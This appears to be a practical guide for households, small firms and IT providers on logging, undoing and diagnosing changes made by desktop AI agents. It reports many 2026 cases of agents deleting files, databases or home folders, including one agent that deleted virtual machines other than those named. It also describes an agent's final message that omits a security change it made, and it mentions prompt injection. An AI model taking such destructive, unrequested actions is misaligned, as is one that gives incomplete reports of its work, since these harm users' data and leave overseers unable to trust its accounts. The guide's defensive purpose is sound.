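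An agent that runs in the user's own session is harder to tell apart from the user. According to Microsoft's developer site, Windows can tag the processes such an agent starts, and Entra, the company's identity service for organisations, "will help" separate the agent's actions from a person's. In October 2026, *Microsoft Execution Containers* still described that help as coming "soon". In Entra's records, according to Microsoft's documentation, the activity of an agent with a user account appears among ordinary user events, and an administrator has to check whether an agent was involved.

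In November, Microsoft (2026) announced more tools for organisations, including ways to find and investigate agents running on employees' devices through Agent 365, its management service for agents. In *Microsoft Ignite 2026*, Burgerhout (2026) went through the device management announcements and found that almost everything was still in preview.

Microsoft's Defender security software can also monitor agents on a PC. Scalzi (2026), in *Security Monitoring of AI Agents in Microsoft Defender XDR*, lists four supported agents: Claude Code, two forms of GitHub Copilot and the command-line version of Codex. Defender gets its data through interfaces that the agents' vendors provide, or by inspecting network traffic if an agent has none. In early November this protection was available only in Defender's beta channel, and Scalzi warns that the monitoring features may require an Agent 365 add-on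 or Microsoft's E7 licence.

Home users get less of a record. Pureinfotech's *Microsoft adds AI agent support to Windows 11* describes an optional taskbar view that shows an agent's progress as it works and notifies the user when it finishes. This helps someone who is watching, but it doesn't provide a history. Help Net Security's *Microsoft tightens Windows security with app transparency and user consent* reports that Microsoft also plans a consent system for Windows that will record permission decisions so that users can review and change them. That record would show that the owner let the agent use a folder, but not what the agent did there. The tamper-evident audit log appears to have remained a principle, with no version that a household could open and check.

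Every edition of Windows includes Event Viewer, which lets an owner read the computer's ordinary event logs. The entries consist largely of event numbers and account names, and they don't include the reason for a change, such as getting a scanner to work. An IT provider may find useful traces in the logs, but most owners won't.

### Who can get the records

Access to Claude Cowork's activity records depends heavily on the subscription. In March 2026, Anthropic warned organisations that Cowork activity did not appear in audit logs, data exports or the Compliance API, which lets a customer's compliance staff retrieve records. Conversation history stayed on the user's computer. Syracuse University's *Claude Cowork* gives the missing records as the most critical reason for keeping the product switched off across the university.

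Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* later announced a beta that lets Enterprise customers retrieve prompts, responses and tool activity in a single transcript. *Securing Claude Cowork*, a guide from the security vendor Harmonic Security, dates general availability to 26 August 2026. It adds that the separate audit-log export still has no Cowork events, and that the Compliance API's activity feed excludes activity from before a customer turned it on.

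Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* explains how Team and Enterprise organisations can also send a live stream of events to their own monitoring software. The stream shows whether the user approved or rejected each action, or whether it ran under existing permissions. The software receives no events until an administrator sets up a destination, so a five-person firm on a Team plan needs someone to do that before anyone asks the agent to fix a problem.

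| Customer | Record available in late 2026 | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, personal plan | Conversation history and a data export | Not described as a log of every action |
| Claude, Team plan | Event stream from Cowork | Needs monitoring software, set up in advance |
| Claude, Enterprise plan | Event stream and full session transcripts | Transcripts need the Compliance API |
| Organisation using Defender | Monitoring of four agents on PCs | Beta software; may need an extra licence |
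| Member of a ChatGPT Edu workspace | Export of the member's own data | The workspace administrator has to allow it |

The last row comes from OpenAI's help page for universities and schools. It shows that the person who gave the agent its task may need somebody else's permission to get the record, which is also a problem for employees.

A household or sole trader is usually on a personal plan. Anthropic's *Export your Claude data* says that Free, Pro, Max and Ultra users can export their conversation and account data, but not the original files they uploaded. The user requests the export in the privacy settings, and Anthropic emails a download link that expires after 24 hours. The conversation data might not include each command with its inputs. Personal plans also don't include the event stream or the Compliance API.

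Where the agent ran can also affect whether its record survives. For Cowork projects, Anthropic keeps data from local sessions on the user's computer and data from cloud sessions with the user's Claude account. If the computer fails, the local history may be lost.

Before deleting an old session so that it doesn't keep its permissions, as advised earlier, the owner should export the conversation and check that the file opens. Anthropic warns that organisations' exports leave out anything users have already deleted, and a personal user would be unwise to assume that their own export will include it.

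Since none of this guarantees a proper log, the owner can make a rough one by using a phone to photograph the Wi-Fi network's properties screen and the advanced sharing settings screen before and after the agent works on the printer. The pictures show the old and new values with a date, though not who made a change, and comparing them would reveal D in a few seconds.

### Privacy and how long to keep a log

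A log detailed enough to settle a dispute can also expose private information. File paths often contain clients' names, and commands may contain passwords. A request can reveal that a family is in debt or that an employee is ill. In a firm, the log also shows the employer what each person asked the agent to do.

Vendors have responded by recording less. In current versions of Claude's desktop app, the event stream leaves out prompts, responses and tool inputs unless an administrator turns them on, but it still includes email addresses and the paths of connected folders. Leaving out this content protects privacy but makes the record less useful as evidence. If an agent ran a command to turn off password-protected sharing, the default entry would show that a command ran successfully, but not which one.

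For computer repair, a better compromise is to record the old and new values of settings in full but leave out the contents of files. For deletions, the log should include the names of the deleted files, because otherwise nobody can tell what is missing. The log should never contain passwords.

Logging what agents do is also different from logging who uses them. For *Windows 11 Is Collecting Data on Which Coding Agents and Developer Tools* (2026), Xusheng Li took apart a Windows component and found that it records which coding agents have run on the computer. Windows sends this record to Microsoft unless the user has opted out of optional diagnostic data. Microsoft may therefore learn that a household uses Codex, but this logging gives the household no record of what Codex changed.

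The owner should keep the log for longer than damage is likely to go unnoticed. In the printer example, the client came across the folder after three weeks, but someone might not miss a deleted tax document until they prepare the next year's accounts. For a small firm, a year is a sensible starting point for records of deletions and changes to settings. The owner can delete routine entries, such as checks of the printer's status, after a few weeks. The owner should store the log where the agent can't write to it and keep a copy somewhere other than the laptop.

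### Whether the law requires a log

No general rule in the EU or the United States appears to have required an ordinary desktop agent to keep an action log in late 2026. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and companies that supply or use these systems must keep the logs for at least six months. The high-risk categories cover uses such as hiring, credit scoring and education, and don't normally include an agent that repairs a printer.

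The EU's Cyber Resilience Act comes closer. It requires software sold in the EU, where relevant to the product's risks, to record and monitor internal activity such as changes to data or functions, and to let the user opt out. Its main duties apply from December 2027. It is still unclear how much detail a desktop agent would have to record, and because the requirement concerns security monitoring, a bookkeeper might not be able to read the resulting records.

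Data-protection law already affects firms that keep such logs. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a bookkeeping firm has to protect clients' data, document any breach and avoid keeping personal data longer than necessary. The regulation doesn't specifically require a log of an agent's actions, but a firm without one will struggle to establish whose papers were exposed and for how long. The regulation also gives individuals the right to ask a company for a copy of the personal data it holds about them, normally within a month. An owner on a personal plan can use that right to request records linked to the account, but the vendor can't hand over details it never recorded or a history that existed only on the laptop.

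## Undoing a change, and what real losses show

Rollback means returning a setting, a file or the whole system to its state before a change. An owner can restore a setting from a log that records its old value. But a log can only name a deleted file, not restore its contents, so rolling back anything more than a simple setting depends on a copy that somebody made in advance and that the agent hasn't destroyed.

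### From one setting to the whole disk

| Means | What it restores | What it misses | How to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undo button | One recent change | Earlier changes, and often anything after the user closes the screen | Brighten the screen, click elsewhere and see whether the button is still there |
| Saved copy of old values | Any setting on the list | Settings nobody recorded, and files | Ask someone else to restore one harmless setting from the list alone |
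| Recycle Bin, Trash and file versions | Deleted files and earlier versions of documents | Settings, folders outside the backup, and most files deleted by a command | Delete one test file and overwrite another, then recover both |
| System restore point (Windows) | System files, drivers, installed programs and many settings | Personal files | Check the date of the latest point and click "Scan for affected programs" |
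| Full backup where the agent cannot write | Everything on the disk as it was on the backup date | Work since that date | Restore one folder to a new place and open several files in it |

An undo button is the quickest of these ways to reverse a change, but it is also the first to disappear. A record of the old values lasts longer, whether it is a log entry or photographs of the settings screens. Most settings take seconds to change back once somebody knows which one changed.

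Deleting a file in File Explorer or Finder moves it to the Recycle Bin or Trash, but a delete command normally skips both. Cursor's coding agent has a feature that guards against accidental deletion, but the company told a user in *Cursor/Claude Code deleted my entire Documents folder on macOS* that the feature covers only the editor's built-in tools and that commands bypass it. The owner should therefore also ask the agent to delete a test file and check whether it reaches the bin.

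The next option is to restore an earlier version of the file. Windows has a tool for this called File History, which is off until somebody turns it on. It then copies changed files to an external drive or network folder, every hour by default. It covers Documents, Music, Pictures, Videos, the desktop and any OneDrive files stored on the PC. OneDrive's own folder backup covers much the same folders, and a personal account keeps deleted files in an online recycle bin for 30 days. Neither includes Downloads by default.

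On a Mac, Time Machine keeps hourly copies for the past day, daily copies for the past month and weekly copies for earlier months, as long as the backup disk has room. It also keeps snapshots on the Mac's own disk for about a day.

A Windows restore point returns the system to an earlier state without changing personal files. Windows makes one before some updates and installations, and the owner can make another in a minute by searching for "Create a restore point". Windows 11 now keeps these points for up to 60 days. The feature is off on some PCs, so the owner should check that it is on before the agent starts. After a restore, the owner should also check that the sharing switches are back as they were.

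In November 2025, Microsoft began testing a broader tool called point-in-time restore. The first version saved programs, settings and local files together about once a day and kept each copy for up to 72 hours. Going back to a copy discards all later work on the disk, so the owner has to save recent files elsewhere first. Three days may be enough for a laptop that stops working overnight, but it would not have been enough for the bookkeeping firm, whose client came across the scan folder after three weeks.

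Restore points and snapshots sit on the computer's own disk, and a program with administrator rights can delete them, as ransomware routinely does. A full backup on a separate device avoids this. The Windows Backup app copies chosen folders to OneDrive and saves settings and a list of installed apps, but it doesn't make a full backup.

### Reversing the five printer changes

B, C and D are switches with two positions, so an owner who knows the agent changed one can reverse it in seconds without a record of the old value. A is harder to undo without a record. The owner wouldn't want the broken connection back, but may want the old paper tray and double-sided settings, which re-adding the printer may have replaced with the defaults.

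Reversing a change can also break whatever has come to depend on it. Turning file sharing off again (C) stops scans from arriving. So does turning password-protected sharing back on (D), because the scanner has been connecting without a password. An owner who sees only the failed scan may conclude that the protection was the problem and switch it off again. The owner should therefore enter the user name and password on the printer when restoring D.

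Restoring D closes the folder, but it can't take back any scans that somebody copied in the three weeks before. The firm can learn from the log when the exposure began, but probably not who opened or copied the scans, if anyone did, because Windows doesn't normally record which shared files people open unless an administrator turned on that kind of auditing beforehand.

Undoing E means recovering files, since there is no old value to restore, and most of the usual places to look for copies would not have them. A delete command would have bypassed the Recycle Bin, whose default size limit is below 40 GB on many laptops anyway. File History and OneDrive leave out Downloads, and restore points don't include personal files. Point-in-time restore would help for about three days, and after that only a full backup would help.

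Recovery software is a poor substitute for a backup. It searches the disk for data that the system has marked as deleted but not yet overwritten. But most laptops now have solid-state drives, which usually clear data soon after it is deleted.

### How well documented the losses of 2026 are

In 2026, users reported losses far larger than 40 GB of downloads, often after routine requests. Most of these reports rest on a single person's account.

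In July, several people reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had deleted their files, and OpenAI confirmed such cases. Willison (2026) reproduces a statement by OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, who investigated "a handful of reports" and found that most involved Codex running with full access, without containment or automated review. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* adds that OpenAI calls such deletions extremely rare, accepts that they shouldn't happen even with full access, and has promised extra safeguards. The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) is an incident-monitor entry on the same events, but a model wrote it from press reports, so it adds no independent evidence.

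Matt Shumer, the founder of an AI company, and Bruno Lemos, a developer, were among the users who complained that month. 鹭羽 (2026) describes both losses in *危！GPT-5.6会自动删文件，AI初创老板痛失整台Mac*. Techzine connects Shumer's loss to the fault that Sottiaux described.

William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, is one of the few people in these reports who is not a developer. Tom's Hardware covers his case in *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire*, and Говорит Москва's *Нейросеть Claude удалила годовые лекции профессора из Чикаго* reports that he published his conversation with the agent. The conversation is better evidence than a complaint alone, though it is still the agent's own account of what it did.

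Several well-known cases have a single witness. The story of 48,000 deleted files appeared in several outlets, but SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* relies on TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, which relies on a Reddit post that the developer has since deleted. Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, notes that nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss. A Reddit user is also the only source for the deleted profile in Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* has a named source, the developer Sebastien Guillemot.

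The remaining cases in the table come from vendors' support forums. Cursor replied at length in *Cursor Agent deleted all personal data on D* and suggested ways to recover the files, but did not establish what its agent had run. Users of OpenAI's forum gathered similar complaints in *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*.

| Case | Task given | What reportedly happened | Did a person approve the deletion? | Record | What came back |
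|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop folder on drive D:, June (Cursor) | Clean up the desktop | The agent deleted more than 30 years of personal files | Not stated | The user's description | Nothing usable |
| Personal folders on drive D: (Codex) | Move downloaded source code to D: | About 240 GB disappeared | Full access was on | Agent's messages, quoted by the user | Only plain text files |
| Projects on drive X: (Codex) | Move a project folder | Other files in the parent folder disappeared | Not stated | A delete command, posted by the user | The data, from network storage |
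| Shumer's Mac, July (GPT-5.6) | A coding task | The agent deleted almost all his files | Not stated | Agent's message afterwards | Reportedly nothing |
| Lemos's live database, July (GPT-5.6) | Create a little test data | The agent tested the app, then "cleaned up" the database | Not the clean-up | Lemos's posts | He had a backup one hour old |
| User profile on Windows, August (Claude Opus 5) | Back up the system | The agent deleted the profile folder | Not stated | Command and reply, quoted from the user | Not stated |
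| Guillemot's home folder, August (Claude Opus 4.8) | Write and test a clean-up script | The test deleted 700 GB | Not stated | The developer's account | Not stated; a week's work was lost |
| Software project on Windows, September (Claude Code) | Refresh a second copy of the project | A script deleted 48,218 live files in 103 seconds | Not stated | The script's log | No current remote copy existed |
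| Documents folder on a Mac, September (Codex) | Fill in a spreadsheet template | The folder was empty after the app's first use | The log shows no such request | Session log | Nothing; no backup existed |
| Baude's lecture notes, November (Claude) | Renumber pages | The agent deleted a year of notes and the current syllabus | He was at lunch | Published conversation | Everything, from Dropbox |

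The Mac case from September may not belong in the table. Writing about a friend's computer, the poster in *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* says that Codex had access only to its own folder and had to ask for approval. The session log contained no command that touched Documents, and the Trash had changed five seconds before the app created its folder and started the first session. The poster suspects the app's set-up routine. An action log can rule out the agent's commands in this way, but the cause may lie in a part of the software that the log doesn't cover.

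### Names that led to the wrong folder

In most of these cases, the agent tried to delete or move something harmless but got its location wrong. The September project is the clearest example because the script kept a count.

It involved junctions, which are Windows links that look and behave like ordinary folders but lead to a folder elsewhere on the computer. Suppose the bookkeeper moves the family photos to a second drive and leaves a junction called Photos on the first, so that opening Photos still shows the pictures. Deleting the junction removes only the link, but a program that opens the junction and deletes everything inside will erase the pictures on the second drive. Every Windows PC has some junctions, because Windows creates several for older programs.

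According to Antipov, the agent found that an existing script couldn't refresh the second copy of the project in place, so it wrote its own script to delete the old copy. That copy contained 614 junctions, which are links to other folders. By the developer's reconstruction, the script followed them into the live project and deleted the files there. Its log listed 55,550 deletions, of which only 7,332 belonged to the old copy. The script deleted more than 460 live files a second, so the developer had no real chance to step in. The agent then wrote, "Craig, stop and read. I broke something."

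A preview could have caught this, since a program can count files before deleting them and the script was about to delete more than seven times as many files as the old copy contained. One poster on OpenAI's forum asks for previews before large deletions, for deleted files to go to the Recycle Bin by default, and for a Stop button that ends every process the agent has started.

The July deletions had a similar cause. On a Mac, $HOME stands for the user's home folder. Sottiaux explained that the model tried to reuse that name for a temporary folder and then deleted the real home folder by mistake. In August, the agent apparently did not match /c/Users to C:\Users, which is the same folder, so it treated the user's profile as a misplaced backup. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT 5.3 Codex erases entire hard drive thanks to tiny error* describes a script that was meant to remove temporary Python folders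 but erased a drive because of one misplaced backslash.

OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 describes a different kind of mistake, which happened inside the company. As 鹭羽 recounts it, a user asked the model to delete remote virtual machines 1, 2 and 3. The model couldn't find them, so it chose 5, 6 and 7 instead, knowing that the names differed. It stopped the programs running there and deleted working files. When the user objected, it halted and admitted that some unsaved work might be gone. OpenAI attributes this to a tendency to treat an action as permitted unless someone has expressly ruled it out.

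Many of the tasks involved cleaning, moving or copying files. OpenAI warned in its safety documentation for an earlier Codex model that a simple request such as "clean the folder" can hide destructive commands. Step E is an example. Plain wording in the approval prompt would help here too, since "Delete everything in the user folder harih" would have alarmed the August user more than the command did.

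### Repairs that made things worse

The August agent was trying to correct an error when it deleted the profile folder. It believed it had put the backup in the wrong place and was removing that backup. The user wrote that it then replied, "Sorry, typo."

In *Claude deleted my one week work!*, Saw_Moe, a user of Google's coding software, reported something similar. Saw_Moe quotes the agent's admission that it had deleted the whole project directory while trying to remove one conflicting folder. The command had been running for more than 16 minutes. Google apologised and passed the report to its engineers.

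The Mac user who posted on the Cursor forum lost a project and everything else in its parent folder, downloaded the project again, and asked the agent to fix a fault. Soon afterwards the same folders were empty again. The cause is still unknown, and Cursor couldn't tell which agent was involved because the user mentioned both Cursor's own agent and Claude Code. The user lost the files a second time by resuming work before anyone had found the cause.

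After a loss, the owner should therefore stop the agent rather than ask it to repair the damage. The agent may have misunderstood where the files were, and it still has the permissions that let it delete them. Cursor advised the user who lost the desktop folder to write nothing more to the drive, and ideally not to use the computer at all, because new data can overwrite what remains of the deleted files. The user had already tried recovery software, but the files it returned were the right size and filled with zeros. Cursor suggested a professional recovery service as the best remaining option, without promising that it would work.

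### Whose losses go unreported

Most of these people write software, and most of the reports appeared on programming forums. yurukusa's *Three Claude Code data-loss incidents from destructive git in fourteen days* collects three more from Claude Code's public issue tracker, all from late April and early May. A household that loses its photographs may not know that such a tracker exists, or that an agent caused the loss.

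Developers may also give agents wider permissions and ask them to delete more than households do, which should produce more accidents, but they may be better able to spot and undo a mistake. It is therefore hard to guess from their experience whether a bookkeeper faces a greater or smaller risk.

None of the cases in the table involves a changed security setting. In the closest one, *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, lasertiger reports that Codex damaged a server when asked only to restart it. The user put the cost above $10,000. People notice a broken server or an empty folder much sooner than a change like D, so the lack of reports about such changes is weak evidence that they are rare.

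Some physical damage also goes unnoticed. Antipov (2026), in *37 ТБ мусора за три недели. OpenAI Codex незаметно убивает накопители пользователей*, reported in June that Codex's diagnostic logging had written 37 TB in three weeks. Solid-state drives wear out as programs write to them, and makers commonly rate a one-terabyte model for several hundred terabytes of writes in total. The owner of such a drive would see nothing wrong until it failed, perhaps years early. The writes came from the program's own record-keeping, not from anything the agent chose to do.

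Nobody can calculate a rate of harm from these reports. OpenAI described its handful of cases as "extremely rare" but did not give the total number of sessions. Even with a complete list of losses, calculating a rate would also require the number of tasks that agents finished without trouble, broken down by the agents' permissions.

### A copy the agent cannot reach

The cases show more about which backups survive. The September developer had the project's history in Git, a system that records earlier versions of files. That history was in a hidden folder inside the project, and the script damaged it along with everything else. A second drive protects against the failure of the first, but not against a program with access to both. The Codex user who lost 240 GB had moved personal folders to a second drive to save space, and the agent could write there too.

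The agent couldn't restore the database, but Lemos had made a backup by hand an hour earlier. The files from drive X were recovered from network storage and a program that copies files between devices, and Baude's notes were recovered from Dropbox.

Dropbox and OneDrive copy deletions as well as files, so when an agent empties a synchronised folder on a laptop, the folder soon empties online and on every other connected device. The service keeps deleted files for a limited time, often 30 days, during which the owner can recover them. An owner who relies on this should know how long that period is and should not let the agent use a browser that is signed in to the service.

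For the bookkeeping firm, an external drive is the simplest way to keep a backup. Before asking the agent to repair the printer, the owner makes a full backup, tests it by restoring one client's folder to a new location and opening a few files, and then unplugs the drive. Alternating between two drives is safer, because a backup made after an unnoticed deletion may eventually replace the last copy of the missing files. If the firm uses network storage instead, the IT provider can set it to keep older versions and prevent the agent's account from changing them.

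## Helping a user after an agent has changed something

A backup is useful only after someone has noticed a problem and worked out what it is. Users often can't do either. They call for help about a symptom, such as a scanner that has stopped working, and may not mention the agent because it finished its job weeks earlier.

The helper can't easily tell an agent's change from the user's if both worked in the same account, and the user may sincerely deny having touched the setting. Another program may also have made the change. Microsoft's *Strengthening Windows trust and security through User Transparency and Consent* (2026) acknowledges that users increasingly find that apps have overridden their settings or installed extra software without their knowledge. Add-ons complicate the search further because some of them run on the computer with the same permissions as any other program, as Anthropic's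 *Use Claude Cowork safely* explains.

Since October 2026, new Cowork tasks on Claude's personal plans have run on Anthropic's servers and reached the user's files through the desktop app. A technician who examines the computer may therefore find the changed setting but no record of the conversation that led to it.

### Symptoms that look like something else

Even an agent that changes nothing important can leave the computer behaving oddly. Microsoft lists three known side effects of agent sessions in preview versions of Windows:

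| What the user sees | What the user may suspect | Microsoft's explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The PC won't go to sleep | A faulty battery or update | Copilot still has an active conversation | Close the conversation, or right-click Copilot's icon in the system tray and choose "Quit" |
| A warning at shutdown that someone else is using the PC | An intruder | A Copilot Actions conversation is still active | The same |
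| Unfamiliar profile folders with names ending in a dollar sign | An intruder or malware | Management software created profiles for agent accounts and did not remove them | Wait for Microsoft's fix |

Only organisations that use a particular Microsoft tool for managing administrator rights should see the leftover profiles. Microsoft last updated the list in December 2025 and may have fixed all three problems since.

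The workarounds are simple, but the user has to suspect Copilot before looking for them. Most people whose laptop won't sleep would check the power settings first. A helper can save a lot of time by asking early in the call whether an AI agent has worked on the computer, and when.

### What to do, in order

1. Stop the agent. End the task in the app, then quit the app. Closing the laptop isn't enough for Claude Cowork, because a cloud session keeps running and can reach the computer again when the desktop app reconnects. Pause any scheduled tasks too.
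2. Write nothing more to a disk that has lost files. Installing recovery software on that disk counts as writing to it.
3. Save the log and the conversation. Don't delete the task to get rid of the problem. When a user deletes a Cowork task, Anthropic removes it from the task history at once and from its servers within 30 days. Users can't share a Cowork session with a helper, so they have to send screenshots or an export.
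4. List what has changed since the machine last worked properly. Include updates, new programs and anything people changed by hand.
5. Reverse the changes one at a time, starting with security settings. Test after each one, or nobody will know which change mattered.
6. Confirm the result. Try the thing that failed, and for a security setting, also try the thing that should now be impossible.

A helper should save the records before reversing anything, because a repair overwrites the current settings, which may be the only evidence of what the agent did. If strangers can open a folder on the computer, the helper should disconnect the computer from the network before taking screenshots. This blocks their access immediately and leaves the settings unchanged.

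Security settings come first even when they have nothing to do with the complaint, because the longer a password check stays off, the more time someone has to copy the files. A delay in fixing a broken scanner is only a nuisance.

### The call from the bookkeeping firm

Three weeks after the agent repaired the printer, the owner phones the IT provider. A visiting client has just opened other people's tax papers on her own laptop, and the owner thinks someone has hacked the firm.

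The IT provider asks the owner to turn off the laptop's Wi-Fi. This stops other devices from reaching the scan folder, but it also prevents remote help, so the owner has to operate the laptop. The IT provider then asks whether any person or program has worked on the network or the printer lately, and the owner remembers the agent. They quit its app and check that it has no scheduled tasks. No files are missing, so they can go straight to the records.

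The owner opens the conversation on a phone and reads out the agent's final message, which mentions file and printer sharing (C) but not password-protected sharing (D).

An IT provider who trusted that self-report would turn off C, see that strangers could no longer open the folder, and end the call. Scanning would then stop, so the next morning the owner or the agent would turn sharing back on. The folder would be open to strangers again because D was still in force.

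The IT provider has the owner read out the sharing settings and compare them with the photographs taken before the repair. If there were no photographs, they could compare the settings with the Windows defaults, which include password-protected sharing. They also check which updates and programs the laptop has installed since then. The comparison reveals D.

The owner photographs the screen, turns password-protected sharing back on and reconnects the Wi-Fi. A colleague tries to open the folder from a device that has no login on the laptop, and Windows blocks access. A test scan also fails, as the IT provider expected. The owner enters a user name and password on the printer, and the next scan arrives. C stays on because scanning depends on it, and the office Wi-Fi stays set to private, but the IT provider asks the owner to check that the home Wi-Fi is set to public. After a restart, they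 repeat both tests.

The IT provider notes when the protection was turned off and when it was turned back on, since the firm's clients will want to know how long their papers were exposed. If the log doesn't show when it was turned off, the date of the conversation is the best substitute.

### Reaching a person at the vendor

The owner may also want the vendor to explain what happened. Anthropic's *How to get support* and OpenAI's two support pages, *How can I contact support?* and *AI phone support*, describe who can reach a human:

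| Customer | First contact | Human help |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, free | Chatbot | Only for deleting an account, if the user can't do it alone |
| Claude Pro, Max or Ultra | Chatbot | Yes, in writing |
| Claude Team, owner | Chatbot | Yes, in writing |
| Claude Team, other members | Chatbot | Only if the owner asks on their behalf |
| ChatGPT, by chat | Chatbot | Possible if the chatbot can't solve the problem |
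| ChatGPT, by phone in the United States, Canada and Australia | AI voice agent | No |

OpenAI's phone agent can't open a case, transfer the caller to a person or guarantee a follow-up. Someone who calls about deleted files may therefore hang up reassured without having filed a report.

Getting a reply from a human can take a long time. In *I've been waiting over a month for Anthropic support to respond*, Vecchioni (2026) describes asking for a person about a billing problem on 7 March, following up twice that month and still having no reply in April. One customer's complaint doesn't show how long people usually wait. A report of damage might get a faster reply, since Anthropic says response times depend on the plan and the severity of the problem.

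OpenAI asks users to include in their first message the time and time zone of the problem, the steps that led to it, their plan, their operating system and screenshots without personal data. Anthropic asks customers to keep one conversation per problem, because a duplicate usually slows the answer. A customer can also copy in their IT provider on an email reply, so that a bookkeeper doesn't have to relay technical questions.

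None of these three pages offers to repair a computer, recover files or pay for damage. OpenAI's phone page lists the right channels for fraud, privacy and copyright problems, but has no entry for an agent that changed or deleted something. Anthropic tells Cowork users in its safety guide that they remain responsible for everything Claude does on their behalf, including data it modifies and actions it takes by controlling the screen. Whatever the legal force of that statement, users shouldn't expect the support team to fix the computer.

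### Help from other companies

The company that made the computer or its operating system can sometimes help with damage it didn't cause. Particle.news' *VC Says Anthropic's Claude Agent Deleted 15 Years of Family Photos* summarises the account of Nick Davidov, an investor who gave Claude Cowork permission to remove temporary Office files. The agent deleted a folder of family photographs with a command that bypassed the Trash, and Davidov had no Time Machine backup. Apple's support staff told him that iCloud Drive keeps deleted files for 30 days, and he restored tens of thousands of items.

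Microsoft offers a free program, Windows File Recovery, for recovering deleted files from a Windows disk. It can't recover files from cloud storage or network folders, and it works only by typed commands, so many households would need someone to run it for them. HP's *How to Recover Deleted Files in Windows 10* recommends it to people who find nothing in the Recycle Bin.

Households without an IT provider can pay for general technical help. In the UK, the consumer organisation Which? advertises one-to-one support from £4.99 a month in *How to recover deleted files from your PC or external drive*. Someone who can look at the sharing settings with the user is likely to be more useful than a vendor's chatbot, even if that person has no special knowledge of agents.

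### When the IT provider has agents too

Business of Tech (2026), a publication for IT providers, warns that clients will expect providers to fix problems that agents cause and settle arguments over who approved what, even if nobody has hired or paid the providers to control those agents. Before it installs an agent, the bookkeeping firm should ask whether its support contract covers fixing the agent's mistakes and at what hourly rate.

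IT providers are also starting to run agents on their clients' machines. According to CRN's *8 New AI Tools Aimed At Transforming An MSP's Operations*, the software company Kaseya sells these providers a platform that can sort support requests, contain security threats, check backups and carry out repairs without constant attention from a technician. One technician's approval could therefore affect many firms whose staff never saw an approval prompt.

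MetaCTO's *AI for managed service providers* recommends limiting each run to one client and the systems that client's agreement permits, with separate rights for reading information, proposing a step and carrying it out. The guide is marketing material from a company that sells such automation, but the advice is sound, because an agent that may read every client's records shouldn't automatically be able to change every client's computers.

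The IT provider should open a ticket for each change before the agent starts. The ticket should record the computer, the old and new values, who approved the change and whether an agent or a technician made it. A technician can approve routine work, such as restarting the print service, under a standing agreement with the client. The client should approve anything that deletes files, gives more people access to them or interrupts work.

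Owners need to be told about a change even when it makes their computer safer. Suppose the IT provider's agent finds overnight that password-protected sharing is off and turns it back on. The next morning scanning fails, and the owner asks the desktop agent to fix it. That agent may turn the protection off again, and the two agents could keep undoing each other's work while both report success. A short message to the owner would prevent this: "We turned on password protection for your shared folders. The printer now needs a user name and password. Please call us before changing this."

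### False support staff

Criminals pose as support staff, and a user with a strange warning on the screen is an easy target. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, gives these figures for false technical and customer support:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 37,560 | 36,002 | 47,794 |
| Reported losses | $925 million | $1.46 billion | $2.13 billion |

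Only investment fraud and business email fraud cost victims more than false support in 2025. People aged 60 or over made 21,333 of the complaints about false support and lost $1.04 billion. The average loss was about $45,000 per complaint, though people who lose small sums may not report them. Only 574 of the complaints mentioned AI, and the FBI doesn't count how many involved a fake agent.

Microsoft's *Protect yourself from tech support scams* describes how these scams usually work. The scammer phones the user, or displays a full-screen warning with a number to call, and persuades the user to install a program that gives remote access. The scammer then presents ordinary system messages as signs of trouble. A scammer could use a genuine Windows warning that someone else is using the PC very effectively in this way.

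An agent makes fraud harder to spot because users now expect software to interrupt them with requests. Four checks help:

- Where is the request? A web page can imitate any window. The user should close the browser, open the agent's app from the Start menu and look for the same request in the task. If a full-screen warning won't close, Microsoft's *Warning signs of tech scams* advises restarting the device immediately.
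- Is there a task behind it? An agent with no current or scheduled task has no reason to ask for anything.
- What does it ask for? A phone call, a payment to fix the computer or a one-time code read out to a stranger all point to fraud. Genuine Microsoft error messages never contain a phone number.
- Who made contact? Microsoft never offers unsolicited technical support, and OpenAI never starts a call or chat. Anthropic has no support phone line, though Enterprise customers can arrange live sessions, so a household that gets a call from "Claude support" should hang up.

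A real IT provider may also ask for remote access, so the owner should hang up and call the number on an old invoice.

These four checks establish where a request came from, but a genuine agent can still ask for something harmful. Change D, for example, would have passed all four. An agent may follow instructions hidden in a web page or email, an attack known as prompt injection. Anthropic tells users to stop the task and report it if Claude suddenly turns to unrelated topics or asks for sensitive information without a reason.

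A user who has let a criminal into their computer should disconnect it and phone the bank from another device. The FBI advises victims to keep original records, including payment details and the phone numbers and websites the criminals used.

### What product makers could change

Much of the IT provider's work on the phone consisted of finding out what had changed. Windows could show this on one screen:

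| Changed by an agent on 24 November | Before | Now | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password-protected sharing, all networks | On | Off | Undo |
| File and printer sharing | Off | On | Undo |
| Office Wi-Fi | Public | Private | Undo |
| Office printer | Not responding | Added again | Details |

With this list, the owner could have read D out in the first minute of the call. The operating system, not the agent, should compile the list. If Windows can't determine whether an agent made a change, it could still list the change and mark its author as unknown, because a helper can reverse a change without knowing who made it.

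Microsoft says its planned consent system for Windows will make agents' behaviour more visible, but the system concentrates on access to files, cameras and microphones and on unwanted installations rather than on changed settings.

Some smaller improvements would need little new technology. The shutdown warning could name Copilot and the unfinished task instead of "someone else". Vendors could let a user give a helper temporary, read-only access to one session, with clients' names hidden. Their support menus could include an option, "An agent changed or deleted something", that attaches the relevant part of the log once the user agrees, so that a bookkeeper doesn't have to describe a setting she has never heard of.

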